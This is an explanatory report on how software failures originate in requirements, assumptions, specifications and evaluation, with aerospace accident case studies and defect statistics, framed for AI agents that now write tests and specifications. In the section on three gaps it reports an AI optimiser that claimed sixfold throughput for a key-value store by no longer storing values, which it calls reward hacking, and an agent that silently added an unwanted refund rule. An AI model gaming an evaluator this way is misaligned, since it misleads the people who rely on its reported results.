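# Where failures originate when AI moves from implementing requirements to setting them

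## Requirements, specifications, and the difference between verification and validation

A computer system can fail because its builders made a mistake or because people asked for the wrong thing. Engineers have long held that many serious failures start with what people asked for. How good is the evidence for that, and what follows from it now that AI agents (AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) have begun to write tests, specifications and measures of success as well as code?

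Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, cites papers on the "requirements problem" going back to 1976 and writes that people have repeatedly named poor requirements as the major cause of late, over-budget and disappointing software. This is a widely held opinion, not a measured result. Testing it requires terms for the different things that can be wrong with a system, most of which come from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out and writing down what a system is for.

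### Seven terms

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, used the controller of a lift as an example, and a lift can illustrate all seven terms.

| Letter | Term | Meaning | In a lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Stakeholder intent | What the people responsible for a system want it to do, much of it never written down | Passengers reach their floor safely, without a jolt or a long wait |
| R | Requirement | A written statement of what should be true in the world when the system works | When someone presses a button, the car comes to that floor |
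| S | Specification | A statement of how the system itself must behave at its boundary so that R comes true | When the floor sensor comes on, switch the motor off |
| M | Environment assumptions | What the builders take to be true of the world in which the system will run | Once the motor is off, a rising car travels another 8 inches |
| P | Implementation | The code, configuration or other work product meant to satisfy S | The controller's program |
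| E | Evaluator | Whatever accepts or rejects the work, such as a test suite, a reviewer, a proof checker or a score | Tests against a simulated lift |
| W | Real world | Everything the system will actually meet, known or unknown | The actual shaft, motor, brakes and passengers |

Engineers often call M the "environment model". The word has nothing to do with AI models.

R and S are easy to confuse because people ordinarily call both "requirements". R concerns the things a customer cares about, and one can usually state it without mentioning the machine. S is more restricted, because the machine cannot detect the lift car directly. The machine shares only a few events and states with the world, such as the motor switch and the floor sensors, and S may refer only to those. Jackson asks that S reduce to instructions of the form "whenever condition c holds, cause event e within time t" or "whenever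 c holds, do not permit e". The machine must be able to work out c from the history of the events and states it shares with the world. A programmer can then implement S without knowing anything about lifts.

M has to connect the two. In Jackson's lift, the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor. If the controller cuts the motor at that moment and the car travels another 8 inches, it stops a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which is close enough. If worn brakes let the car travel 12 inches instead, it stops 3.75 inches too high, even though the program still satisfies S.

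### What has to hold for a system to work

Jackson and the computer scientist Pamela Zave gave this a general form in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". In Zave's own account of the paper, the environment is the only thing that matters when it comes to requirements. In the notation above, their condition has two parts:

- M, S ⊢ R (the assumptions and the specification together entail the requirement)
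- P satisfies S

Together, these imply that a machine running P will make R true in any world that behaves as M describes. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course definitions drawn from the 1997 paper, classifies the statements by grammatical mood. Statements in M are indicative, which means they describe the world as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. Those in R and S are optative, which means they describe what people want the machine to bring about.

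Jackson requires that M and S entail R, not merely that R happens to be true whenever M and S are, because the weaker claim would be another assertion about the environment and would need its own evidence. Entailment means that someone who accepts M and S and knows nothing else about the environment can deduce R. Every fact the argument relies on must therefore appear in M, where an expert can examine it and object. Van Lamsweerde, who calls such deductions "satisfaction arguments", adds that the statements must also be consistent with one another, because anything follows from a contradiction.

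The condition also helps diagnose failures. If R turns out false in the real world, at least one of these must be true: P does not satisfy S, R does not follow from M and S, or something in M is untrue. If R is true but the people responsible are still unhappy with the result, R was a poor statement of I.

Verification is checking that P meets S, and validation is checking that R, S and M fit what people need in real use. In the common short version, given in NASA's software engineering handbook, verification confirms that engineers are building the product correctly, and validation confirms that they are building the right one. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, splits each activity in two. To verify, engineers check that the program, on its particular computer, satisfies S, and that S satisfies R given the assumptions. To validate, they check that they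 found and understood all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the domain.

Some of these four questions are much easier to answer than others. Easterbrook thinks that checking P against S is entirely objective if S is precise enough, and that a machine could conceivably do it. Checking S against R also means comparing written statements, so logic can settle it where those statements are formal. Teams can easily skip this check, because tests built from S don't check S itself. The validation questions have no second document to compare with, and one of them, "Did we miss any?", is about things nobody wrote down.

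Whether a system meets its requirement can also depend on where it is used. Easterbrook describes a door that opens when someone types a valid password, which serves the requirement that only authorised people get in. This works in an office where people keep their passwords to themselves. It fails in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. The program P still meets its specification S there, but the assumption that people keep their passwords secret is false.

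### Reverse thrust on a wet runway

The best-known teaching example is about braking an aircraft. Reverse thrust turns part of an engine's airflow forward to slow the aircraft after touchdown, and no one wants it to come on in flight. In a set of lecture slides, Easterbrook (2004), in *Verification and Validation*, sets the problem out like this:

- R: reverse thrust shall only be enabled when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
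- M: the wheel sensors give pulses if and only if the wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the wheel pulses are on.

Under S, reverse thrust is enabled exactly when there are pulses. Under M, there are pulses exactly when the wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Reverse thrust is therefore enabled exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, as R requires. Suppose the flight software implements S without bugs.

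Then the aircraft lands on standing water and aquaplanes, sliding along the runway on a film of water without its wheels turning. With no wheel pulses, the software correctly keeps reverse thrust off just when the pilots need it. No test of P against S could have found this, because P does what S requires. The fault is in the words "if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway" in M.

Taken literally, the "only" in R rules out reverse thrust off the runway but does not guarantee it on the runway. An aircraft sliding along the runway with its reversers locked therefore satisfies R, although it violates the unwritten intention that the reversers also be available whenever the aircraft is down and moving. The example works as teachers usually tell it only if R means "if and only if". On a strict reading, this textbook illustration of a false assumption also contains an incomplete requirement.

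Van Lamsweerde traces the example to a 1995 book by Jackson and connects it with an Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw, saying only that the accident "might have resulted" from the false assumption about wheels. That caution is wise, because the real aircraft worked differently. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board. The aircraft's reversers opened only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, regardless of wheel rotation. The ground spoilers, panels on the wing that reduce lift, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

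The crew had added about 20 knots to their approach speed after warnings of windshear, and they put the right wheels down first to counter a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, with the wings still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. The left gear did not register a landing until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilots had set the reverser levers to full about five seconds before that, and the aircraft covered some 410 metres while they waited. The commission estimated that it would have needed about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop. The two distances can't be directly subtracted because engines take time to spin up, but the delay caused by the lock was still significant.

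So the real case has the same structure as the textbook one, but its false assumption is that an aircraft on the runway has weight on both legs. Water still mattered, because the wheel brakes could not work until the wheels spun up. They began to work about four seconds after the left gear came down, and the commission thought the aircraft had probably aquaplaned from the start. An analysis hosted by the University of Bielefeld attributes more of the delay to aquaplaning.

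The commission, however, named the "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew" as the cause, rather than an assumption in the braking logic. The crew had landed with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit when they could still have gone around. The commission also said that design features of the aircraft and limited information about landing distances in the operating manual had affected the crew's actions. It recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override, which the pilots did not have.

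### Three gaps

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Berkeley, covers the same subject for software that AI agents write. An agent repeatedly revises P until E passes it, while R, M and E stay fixed. The paper names three ways a pass can mislead.

The **requirement gap** is the difference between R and I. It can come from omission, as when a requirement that a database "put and get values" leaves out that it should keep them after a crash. It can also come from ambiguity: "prioritise VIP traffic" may mean one thing to a networking team and another to billing. Two demands may conflict, such as a strict latency target and encryption of every request, with no rule for which takes priority. R may also have been right once, before the people or the regulations changed.

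The **model gap** is the difference between M and W. Some assumptions in M concern the conditions in which P runs, such as workloads, timing, hardware and outside services. Others concern how E observes P. A model gap arises, for example, when a test replaces an outside service with a stand-in that lacks the real service's limit on how many requests it will accept.

An **evaluation gap** exists when P passes E but violates R even in a world that behaves as M describes, usually because the tests did not cover the case. In the reverse-thrust example, the code might miss pulses at one particular speed that the test suite doesn't include.

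Krentsel and colleagues illustrate the two outer gaps with a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An optimiser tasked with speeding one up reported about six times the throughput, but its program no longer stored the values. Because the benchmark's values were predictable, the program kept a seed and regenerated them on demand. There was a requirement gap because R omitted the need to keep whatever clients supply, and a model gap because the benchmark represented real data poorly. Fixing one gap would not have fixed the other. Krentsel and colleagues class this as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the evaluator through behaviour that defeats the intent behind it. Under their definition, reward hacking always exploits the requirement gap or the model gap.

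Their notation has no separate S because their R covers everything from a product document to a formal specification. If we separate S from R, the evaluation gap includes two different mistakes. P may fail to satisfy S, or P may satisfy an S that does not deliver R. A test suite built from S can detect only the first mistake.

For a fixed R and M, a sound proof can close the evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed. The record of proved software helps to test that claim. The boundaries between the gaps are less clear in practice than in theory. Krentsel and colleagues note that M is sometimes only implicit in E. If nobody wrote M down, an analyst has to reconstruct it before deciding whether a bad benchmark was a false model of the world or just a weak test, and two careful analysts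 could reach different conclusions.

### Where a mistake starts, where it surfaces, and which check missed it

In another version of the lift example, the brakes were this weak from the start, but an analyst wrote down 8 inches instead of the true figure, 12. A programmer implemented S faithfully, and every test passed because the testers' simulator also assumed 8 inches. In the first week of use, a passenger tripped on the step.

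The origin of this failure, the stage of work at which somebody introduced the mistake, is the analysis of the environment. People found the mistake in operation. Validating M, for instance by measuring a real lift, should have caught it. The repair may well be a changed constant in the code, so a log that sorts faults by the file the team edited would list it as a coding fault. Researchers who study failures differ in which of these four stages they record, though each is defensible, and the word "cause" can hide which they chose. The Warsaw investigators asked a different question, whose decisions led to the crash, and concluded that it was mostly the crew's.

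Some failures do not originate in a mistake. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program for a graphics processor that passes its tests and runs correctly until a driver update reduces the available memory. The program was acceptable when E accepted it, but then W changed. A classification that requires an origin for every failure will have to assign one to this failure too.

The share of faults that originate in requirements also depends on the stage at which people look. A project might have 100 faults, with 80 in the code and 20 in the requirements or assumptions. If tests built from the specification catch 90% of the coding faults and only 10% of the others, 8 coding faults and 18 of the others reach users. The share that began with requirements or assumptions has then risen from 20% to 69%. These numbers are invented, but the share should rise wherever verification is better than validation.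 A high share of requirements failures among accidents is therefore compatible with a low share among all of a project's defects.

### How much of the work an agent takes over

The same letters can describe what people delegate to an AI agent. When they delegate the least, they supply R, M, S and E, and the agent writes only the code, P. The agent's mistakes are then in P, and an evaluator that someone else set up has a fair chance of catching them. Even then, the agent makes some decisions about requirements, because no specification covers everything and the agent has to do something in the cases S leaves out. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that silently drops duplicate refund requests, a business rule that nobody wanted.

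If the agent also writes the tests, it writes both P and part of E. If it misreads S, it can put the misreading into both, and the tests will pass. If it writes the specification as well, P may meet S, even provably, while S fails to deliver R. The agent will usually also fill in M, often without stating it.

The success metric comes next. It belongs partly to R, as a stated objective such as higher throughput, and partly to E, which measures it. An agent that picks the metric decides what will count as done. A further step is for the agent to choose the goal itself by deciding which requirement is worth pursuing. People still have their intent, but there may be no written statement of it to check the work against.

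| Work given to the agent | What people still set | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Code to a given specification | R, M, S, E | Accident, defect and proof records, as a baseline from human work; traces of agents working to human requirements |
| Tests | R, M, S and the metric | Experiments in which agents write their own tests |
| Specification | R and the metric | Experiments in which agents write specifications; proved software, which shows what can still fail when P meets S |
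| Success metric | A broad goal | Agents optimising a metric that people chose, for comparison; experiments in which agents set the metric |
| Choice of goal | Intent, mostly unwritten | Only indirect evidence, by extension from the rows above |

The human records are evidence about agents only by analogy. They show where mistakes arose when people did all the work, and an agent may well make a different mix of mistakes. Checks on requirements before work begins and evidence from real use apply to every row of the table, because they test R and M against people and the world, regardless of who wrote them.

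## Accident and incident records

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tried to count how often control systems fail because of what people asked for. Its analysts assigned a primary cause to each of 34 incidents involving these systems, which run machines and industrial processes. The 1995 analysis appears unchanged in HSE's *Out of control* (2003), the second edition of a guide for people who design, install and use control systems. The percentages below come from a trade-press notice, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), and the counts are calculated from them.

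| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

HSE classified the incidents by the stage of work where the fault originated, not where it was found or repaired. Specification has a clear lead, with 15 of the 34 incidents, but these are small numbers. If the incidents were a random sample of control-system failures, the 95% confidence interval for the specification share would be about 29% to 61%. Even the lead over changes after commissioning could be due to chance. If the two causes were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would occur about 13% of the time.

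The sample was almost certainly not random. HSE wrote the guide to raise awareness, using case studies of obvious defects that people could have prevented. The guide presents 12 incidents as full case studies, including fatal crushings, amputations, an acid spill and a drilling rig that began to list, and summarizes the other 22. A regulator choosing teaching cases has reason to prefer those in which somebody could have written down the missing precaution in advance. That would raise the share of incidents attributed to specification by an unknown amount.

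The label "specification" is also broad enough to include a missing requirement, a wrong statement of how the machine should behave, and a false assumption about the plant. Some of the seven incidents classed under changes after commissioning may have begun when people altered a plant without checking whether the old requirements still held, which another analyst might call a specification failure.

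Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, attribute a different breakdown to the same HSE study: requirements 40%, hardware 26%, system use 17%, software bugs 11% and maintenance 6%. But 40% does not correspond to a whole number of the 34 incidents, since 13 would be 38% and 14 would be 41%. The figures in the table do correspond to whole incidents, so they are safer to quote.

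ARIA (2015), the French database of industrial accidents, has a review of accidents involving automated systems that groups root causes under eight headings. These include programming, system design, maintenance and weather, but not specification. An accident that HSE would attribute to an inadequate specification has to go under another heading, probably system design or programming. Comparing the two countries by heading would therefore wrongly suggest that inadequate specifications cause no accidents in France.

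### Fifty-five software incidents, mostly in aerospace

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies a larger NASA collection of 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Two NASA teams spent two years searching mission archives, accident reports, books and websites. They kept every case they could document in which software behaved unexpectedly and, in hindsight, might have been written differently. Spacecraft account for 31 of the incidents, launch vehicles and aircraft for eight each, and missiles for two. The other six are well-known medical and commercial cases.

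Prokop asked several separate questions about each incident, so the answers overlap and do not add up to 100%.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the software give wrong output, or none? | Wrong output in 47 (85%), none in 8 (15%) |
| Where in the software did the error first appear? | Code or logic 32 (58%), stored data 9 (16%), sensor input 8 (15%), commands 6 (11%) |
| Could added code have averted the problem? | Yes in 22 (40%) |
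| Was it a traditional programming error? | Yes in 10 (18%) |
| Was it beyond what the project could reasonably have known? | Yes in 9 (16%) |

Prokop's abstract gives the share of programming errors as 16%, but her results and table both have ten of the 55 cases, which is 18%. By "origin" she means the place in the software where an error first appeared, such as a data file or a line of logic. She leaves open why people wrote the software as they did, and says that in all 55 cases it arguably performed exactly as programmed. The 58% of cases with an origin in code or logic therefore include code that faithfully implements a bad requirement, as well as coding mistakes.

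Prokop resists assigning the 40% of errors that involved missing code to the requirements phase, although missing code could be read as a missing requirement. She reasons that real requirements documents are far less detailed than they would have to be to prevent many of these errors. For example, when F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first overseas deployment in 2007, their computers crashed. Prokop thinks a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the problem than a written requirement that software calculations allow for crossing the date line.

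In her table, all nine incidents that she considers reasonably unknowable also involved missing code. In another 13 of the 55 incidents (24%), code was missing but somebody could reasonably have known it was needed. Knowable and unknowable cases are hard to separate. She counts the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as unknowable, describing them as an unanticipated software response to faulty sensor input, though an airliner's designers can surely expect a sensor to fail.

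The incidents outside the 18% classed as programming errors cannot all be called requirements failures either. Only one incident, an Amazon Web Services outage in 2020, counts as both missing code and a programming error, so 24 of the 55 count as neither. In six of these, an operator or controller sent a bad command; in another six, the stored data was wrong; and one arose from sensor input. In the remaining 11, the code existed but did the wrong thing, and Prokop does not try to determine why.

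The 85% figure instead concerns how hard a failure is to notice. A simple timer can detect that a program has stopped responding, but to detect a wrong output, a person or a second program needs an independent way to estimate the right one. Prokop estimates that rebooting, the usual remedy for an unresponsive computer, would have helped in only four of the 55 incidents.

The mix of causes also seems to depend on the industry. Prokop counts six traditional programming errors among the 49 aerospace incidents, or 12%, and four among the six medical and commercial incidents. The three medical cases are the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, a Multidata radiation system and a BD Alaris infusion pump, and she attributes all three to errors in existing code. Six cases chosen because they were well known cannot establish that medical software fails differently from spacecraft software. Medical-device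 recalls would be a better comparison, because manufacturers also recall devices that have not yet hurt anyone.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander lost radio contact as planned when it turned to enter the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and never regained it. It sent no data during the descent, so investigators worked from designs and ground tests. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory named early shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause. The board had little doubt about this but could not rule out other failures, and it found several design weaknesses that could each have ended the mission.

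Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded, with the lander still hanging from its parachute, the sensors tended to give a brief false signal. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the software accepted a signal as a touchdown if it lasted for two consecutive readings. The engineers had started the software before the legs unfolded to avoid a jump in the computer's workload. At an altitude of 40 metres, the software began to use the touchdown indication, treated the earlier false signal as a landing and cut the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at 22 metres per second, or about 80 km/h.

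The engineers wanted a quick cut-off because the lander might tip over unless the engines stopped within 50 milliseconds of a real touchdown. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, contact by the first leg to reach the ground was enough to trigger the shutdown.

People on the project knew about the false signals. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), a review of five losses, Leveson writes that the flight software was meant to protect against premature touchdown signals. But the software requirements did not describe the false signals caused by the legs unfolding, and the designers did not allow for them. Apparently nobody at the reviews of the engine-control software knew about them.

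In the letters introduced earlier, the requirement R, to keep the engines running until the lander is on the ground, was sound. Somebody knew the relevant fact about the world, but it never reached the assumptions M that the software designers worked from, so their specification S did not satisfy R. Anyone who had tried to deduce R from S and a complete M would have failed at the step where the legs unfold.

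NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) records that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for verifying that the system was immune to transient signals. The project tested the whole lander, but with the touchdown sensors wired incorrectly. Leveson notes that after engineers discovered the wiring errors, they did not rerun the tests that could have exposed the software flaw.

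Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL specialists drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the descent could fail, which included premature triggering of the touchdown sensor. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, satisfied the team by describing the software's design and testing. The JPL board later found that the software did not behave as intended. So although the failure probably originated in the requirements, a closer look at the code could still have saved the mission.

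Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) is a press account of the same investigation. Its description of the fault as missing code is as accurate as Leveson's "missing requirement", because the code was never written for lack of a requirement. Prokop also records the case as missing code, with the error appearing at the sensor input.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

Ten weeks earlier, NASA had lost the lander's companion, Mars Climate Orbiter, which approached Mars too low and entered the atmosphere. The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to shed angular momentum, and each firing slightly changed its course. Ground software wrote files of thruster data so that navigators could account for this, but the files were in English units and the navigators' trajectory models used metric ones. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the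 effect of each firing by that factor.

Whether this was a specification failure depends on whether a written specification required metric units, and Leveson found three conflicting accounts of that. It would be a specification failure if, as people often say, the two teams never agreed on units.

- The official investigators seem to have blamed the programmers. They recommended training the development team to follow the project's software interface specification, the document that set out what the files should contain.
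- James Oberg, writing in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, claimed that JPL never specified the units.
- The developers said that the files had to conform to an interface specification from an earlier mission, Mars Global Surveyor, and that this document did require metric units. Their team had reused the earlier mission's software but had to replace one equation because the new spacecraft had a different size of thruster. The old equation had the 4.45 conversion factor buried inside it, with no comment to explain it. The manufacturer supplied the new equation in English units, and the team put it in without the conversion.

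The developers' account deserves some weight because they blamed their own code for breaking a written rule, when they could have said that nobody told them which units to use. If they are right, P failed to satisfy S, which is an ordinary verification failure. Even so, Leveson points out that a good specification of the calculation itself would have mentioned the conversion, so either no such specification existed or nobody consulted it while making the change.

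A test against the interface specification should have caught the error, but the testers compared the output file with hand-calculated reference results that contained the same mistake. During the flight, format errors kept the files out of use for four months. Within about a week of the repair, navigators could see that the data understated the disturbances to the spacecraft's path, but they reported the discrepancies only informally. They also did not learn until long after launch that the spacecraft was sending data they could have checked the files against.

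Prokop classifies the orbiter failure as an error in stored data, not as missing code or a programming error. Based on the developers' account, one could equally say that a programmer left out a multiplication.

### Ariane 5

The European launcher Ariane 5 left its flight path, broke up and exploded on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence started. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, and the failure began in a function that Ariane 5 did not need.

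The function aligned the guidance system before launch. On Ariane 4, it let controllers restart the countdown quickly after a hold, which they had done once, in 1989. It kept running after lift-off, although its results were then meaningless. One step stored a value related to horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer. On Ariane 4, that value could never exceed the integer's upper limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value overflowed.

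The designers had set the guidance computer to shut down after such an error because they assumed that errors came from random hardware faults and that a backup would take over. The backup was running the same software on the same input, so it shut down too, leaving the rocket without guidance or attitude information.

Prokop classifies the Ariane 5 failure as an unprotected overflow, and records it as a code error in traditional programming, with no code missing. Leveson attributes the failure to "specification and design errors". Peter Ladkin, whose analysis Johnson and Holloway quote, calls it a requirements error. The programmers had worked to Ariane 4's requirements. Nobody carried the limit on the velocity value over into Ariane 5's requirements, and the new rocket's planned flight exceeded it.

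All three descriptions are accurate. A programmer could have added a range check, and Leveson notes that the programming language, Ada, made such checks simple. By that reasoning, Prokop might also have answered yes to her question about missing code. But onboard computers have limited capacity and engineers cannot protect every variable, so they have to decide which ones are at risk. To do that they needed Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had jointly agreed to leave out of the requirements and specifications. Leveson found no reason for this in the accident report. The software simulations also used Ariane 4's trajectory. The code had worked on Ariane 4, where its assumption about velocity was true, but that assumption was false for Ariane 5.

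| Accident | How Prokop codes it | How Leveson reads it | Did P satisfy S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | Sensor input, missing code | Incomplete requirements | Probably, but S left out a known signal |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Stored data | Conflicting accounts | No, if the developers are right |
| Ariane 5 | Code or logic, programming error | Specification and design errors | It behaved as designed, but M was false for the new rocket |

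### The claim that most software accidents begin in requirements

Leveson holds that almost all software-related accidents, in aerospace and in other industries, have involved flawed requirements or a misunderstanding about what the software should do, so that the software did what its designers intended but was unsafe. She bases this on accident analyses and on defect data that Robyn Lutz collected from two spacecraft projects. She had made a similar claim in 1986. Ladkin attributes over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems to requirements problems, citing a JPL study that he says "has become folklore".

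Neither collection of incidents shows a share as high as "almost all." HSE's best estimate is 44%, and the top of the interval is 61%. Among Prokop's 55 cases, 40% had missing code. The share that began in the requirements could reach 82% only if it included every case that was not a programming error, even the six bad commands. "Almost all" is easier to defend if Leveson's wording is taken literally, because Leveson wrote that the accidents were "related to" flawed requirements, and an accident can be related to several other things as well.

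She writes that in all five accidents, with one possible exception, the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. The exception is the 1999 loss of a Milstar satellite, where an engineer entered a constant incorrectly. The Climate Orbiter also looks like an exception on two of the three accounts she gives, which leaves three clear cases out of five.

Hindsight is a more general problem. Johnson and Holloway describe a faulty inference that runs roughly as follows: the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so they must have failed to capture a requirement. This reasoning can turn any accident into a missing requirement. Leveson's warning about testing applies equally to requirements. After an accident, she writes, it is always easy to think of a test that would have caught the error, but much harder to show that anyone would have chosen that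 test beforehand.

One can partly guard against this by asking whether anybody had the missing knowledge before the accident. Engineers had seen the Polar Lander's false signals in tests, and the Ariane partners knew the new trajectory and chose to leave it out, so both cases hold up well against the objection. The F-22 failure at the date line is a much weaker case, since everybody knew that the line existed but perhaps nobody had connected it with the navigation software.

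Most accidents have several causes, and picking a primary one takes judgement. The Society of Operations Engineers reports that an HSE analysis of 100 serious incidents almost always found more than one cause. Johnson and Holloway work through an example from October 2002, when an engine on a Boeing 717 lost its fuel supply a few minutes after take-off in Tasmania. Both redundant channels of the engine's electronic controller had failed. Investigators traced one failure to corrupted memory. The software relied on unused memory containing only ones, but some of those ones had flipped to zeros. That looks like a false assumption about the environment. The manufacturer changed the software to fill unused memory with zeros instead.

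The other channel had failed because solder joints cracked as the circuit board heated and cooled, and no change to the software requirements would have fixed them. Both channels used the same type of resistor, so both were vulnerable to the same fault. About three weeks later, the other engine on the same aircraft lost power, and inspectors found cracked joints on both of its channels. Both crews landed safely on one engine. An analyst who stopped at the memory problem would have classified the case as a requirements failure and missed the hardware fault that recurred.

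Johnson and Holloway add that researchers often have a stake in the answer. Requirements engineering is a well-developed field, and people who work in it tend to look for requirements problems. Analysts also classify the same failures differently, which makes any percentage less reliable. Investigators often don't settle where a failure originated. Leveson found that in several of the spacecraft accidents, they implicated the software but never looked closely at how people had developed it. Outsiders who later assign an origin have to infer it from what the reports include.

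The choice of cases may also bias the results. Leveson studied five prominent losses. Prokop's teams took every incident they could document, but that favours expensive failures with public inquiries, and they still missed some. Her table omits the Warsaw runway accident, although the braking logic there behaved in a way nobody wanted and engineers could have written it differently. Aerospace companies also test their code heavily before flight, so the high share of requirements failures in space may partly reflect good verification, as in the earlier example of 100 faults.

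Accident records also have no comparison group of systems without accidents. They can suggest what share of accidents involved a flawed requirement, but they can't show how often such a flaw leads to an accident. Johnson and Holloway think it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to capture all the requirements that software must satisfy over its life. If so, nearly every system is missing some requirements, and finding a missing one after an accident is unsurprising.

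The Polar Lander had a second flaw of this kind. If its receiver failed during the descent, the software was supposed to switch to the backup after a set time without commands. But the timer used after landing did not start until a new command arrived, and a failed receiver could not receive one. Reviews and tests missed this, and engineers found it only when they searched the code to explain the lander's silence. If the lander had touched down safely with a working receiver, the flaw would probably have gone unnoticed. Investigators would have to search successful spacecraft just as thoroughly to learn how much such flaws raise the risk of an accident.

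## Defect records from development projects

Accident records include only flaws that did visible harm. A defect log, the list of problems a team records while building and testing a system, includes harmless faults as well as dangerous ones, and most entries date from before release. Researchers can use the harmless faults as a comparison group to check whether dangerous faults tend to begin at a different stage of work.

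Defect logs do not always include the origin of an error. Glass (1981), in *Persistent Software Errors*, describes the report form that embedded-systems projects used at the time. It had space for the symptoms users saw, the problem in the software and the correction, so the origin had to be inferred from those. The Space Shuttle programme, according to Orr (2015), tracked both when each error that could have killed the crew was introduced and when it was found. However, some of these errors were in software that the programme had released to a test laboratory and a training simulator before verification was complete, and most of those posed no risk to a crew.

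### Voyager and Galileo

The defect data behind Leveson's claim that almost all software accidents involve flawed requirements came from Robyn Lutz of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In a 1993 paper, Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 209 (54%) counted as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Voyager had 87 of these safety-related errors and Galileo had 122.

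The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, a summary of the study, calls Lutz's method a "3 whys" process. She first identified the program fault, then the human error that led to it, and then the flaw in the project's process that made the error likely. In the lift example with weak brakes, the program fault is that the motor cuts out too late. The human error is the analyst's figure of 8 inches, and the process flaw might be that nobody was assigned to measure a real lift.

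The apparent cause of a fault depends on how far back an analyst traces it. At the first step, about half of the faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were "behavioural", meaning that a function existed but did not meet the functional requirements. An analyst who stopped there would probably have blamed the programmers. At the second step, Lutz found that the main human error behind these faults was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. The same error led to most of the faults where the software omitted a necessary operation, such as checking that its input was reasonable, and most of those where it used a wrong value for a condition or limit. Faults involving wrong conditions or limits were safety-related more often (73%) than errors overall (54%).

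Interface faults, in which the software interacted wrongly with another part of the system, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and seldom from poor communication within a team. At the third step, Lutz found hardware behaviour that nobody had documented, and interface specifications that people had not written down or had not passed on. In this report's notation, the developers were working from an incomplete or false M.

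Safety-related errors tended to trace back to inadequate requirements, while the other errors more often traced back to inadequate design. Among the functional faults, Lutz linked the safety-related ones to vague or unsystematic specifications more than twice as often as the rest.

This is better evidence than a collection of accidents, but it supports a narrower claim than people usually draw from it. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. In many of the others, somebody had presumably stated the requirement and somebody else misunderstood it. Such an error is a mismatch between P and S, even though it concerns a requirement, and a tester who read the document correctly could catch it.

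Testing had caught all 387 errors, so the sample leaves out any requirements mistakes that the testers shared, such as the one that probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. The tracing may also be biased. Engineers usually investigate dangerous errors more thoroughly than harmless ones, which makes them more likely to trace the dangerous ones back to the requirements.

### Requirements discovered in testing and in flight

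Lutz and Mikulski's later paper, *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, covers the 189 most critical anomaly reports from the operation of seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999, including the Mars Polar Lander and Mars Climate Orbiter. Operators filed a report whenever a spacecraft behaved unexpectedly, so a report did not always mean the software was defective.

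Only 44 of the 189 anomalies led to a change in the flight software. In 15 of these, engineers changed only the code, and in nine they changed the design logic but not the requirements. Eleven led to requirements changes, and to the authors' surprise, all 11 added something new rather than correcting a requirement that had been wrong. The remaining nine included two faulty patches and five cases with too little information to classify.

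Seven of the 11 dealt with rare events. In one, both units of a redundant pair failed, and the messages that followed overflowed a queue and restarted the computer. In another, debris drifted out of the spacecraft and temporarily kept it from determining its position. The other four made the software compensate for hardware, for instance after a damaged solar panel failed to deploy as planned.

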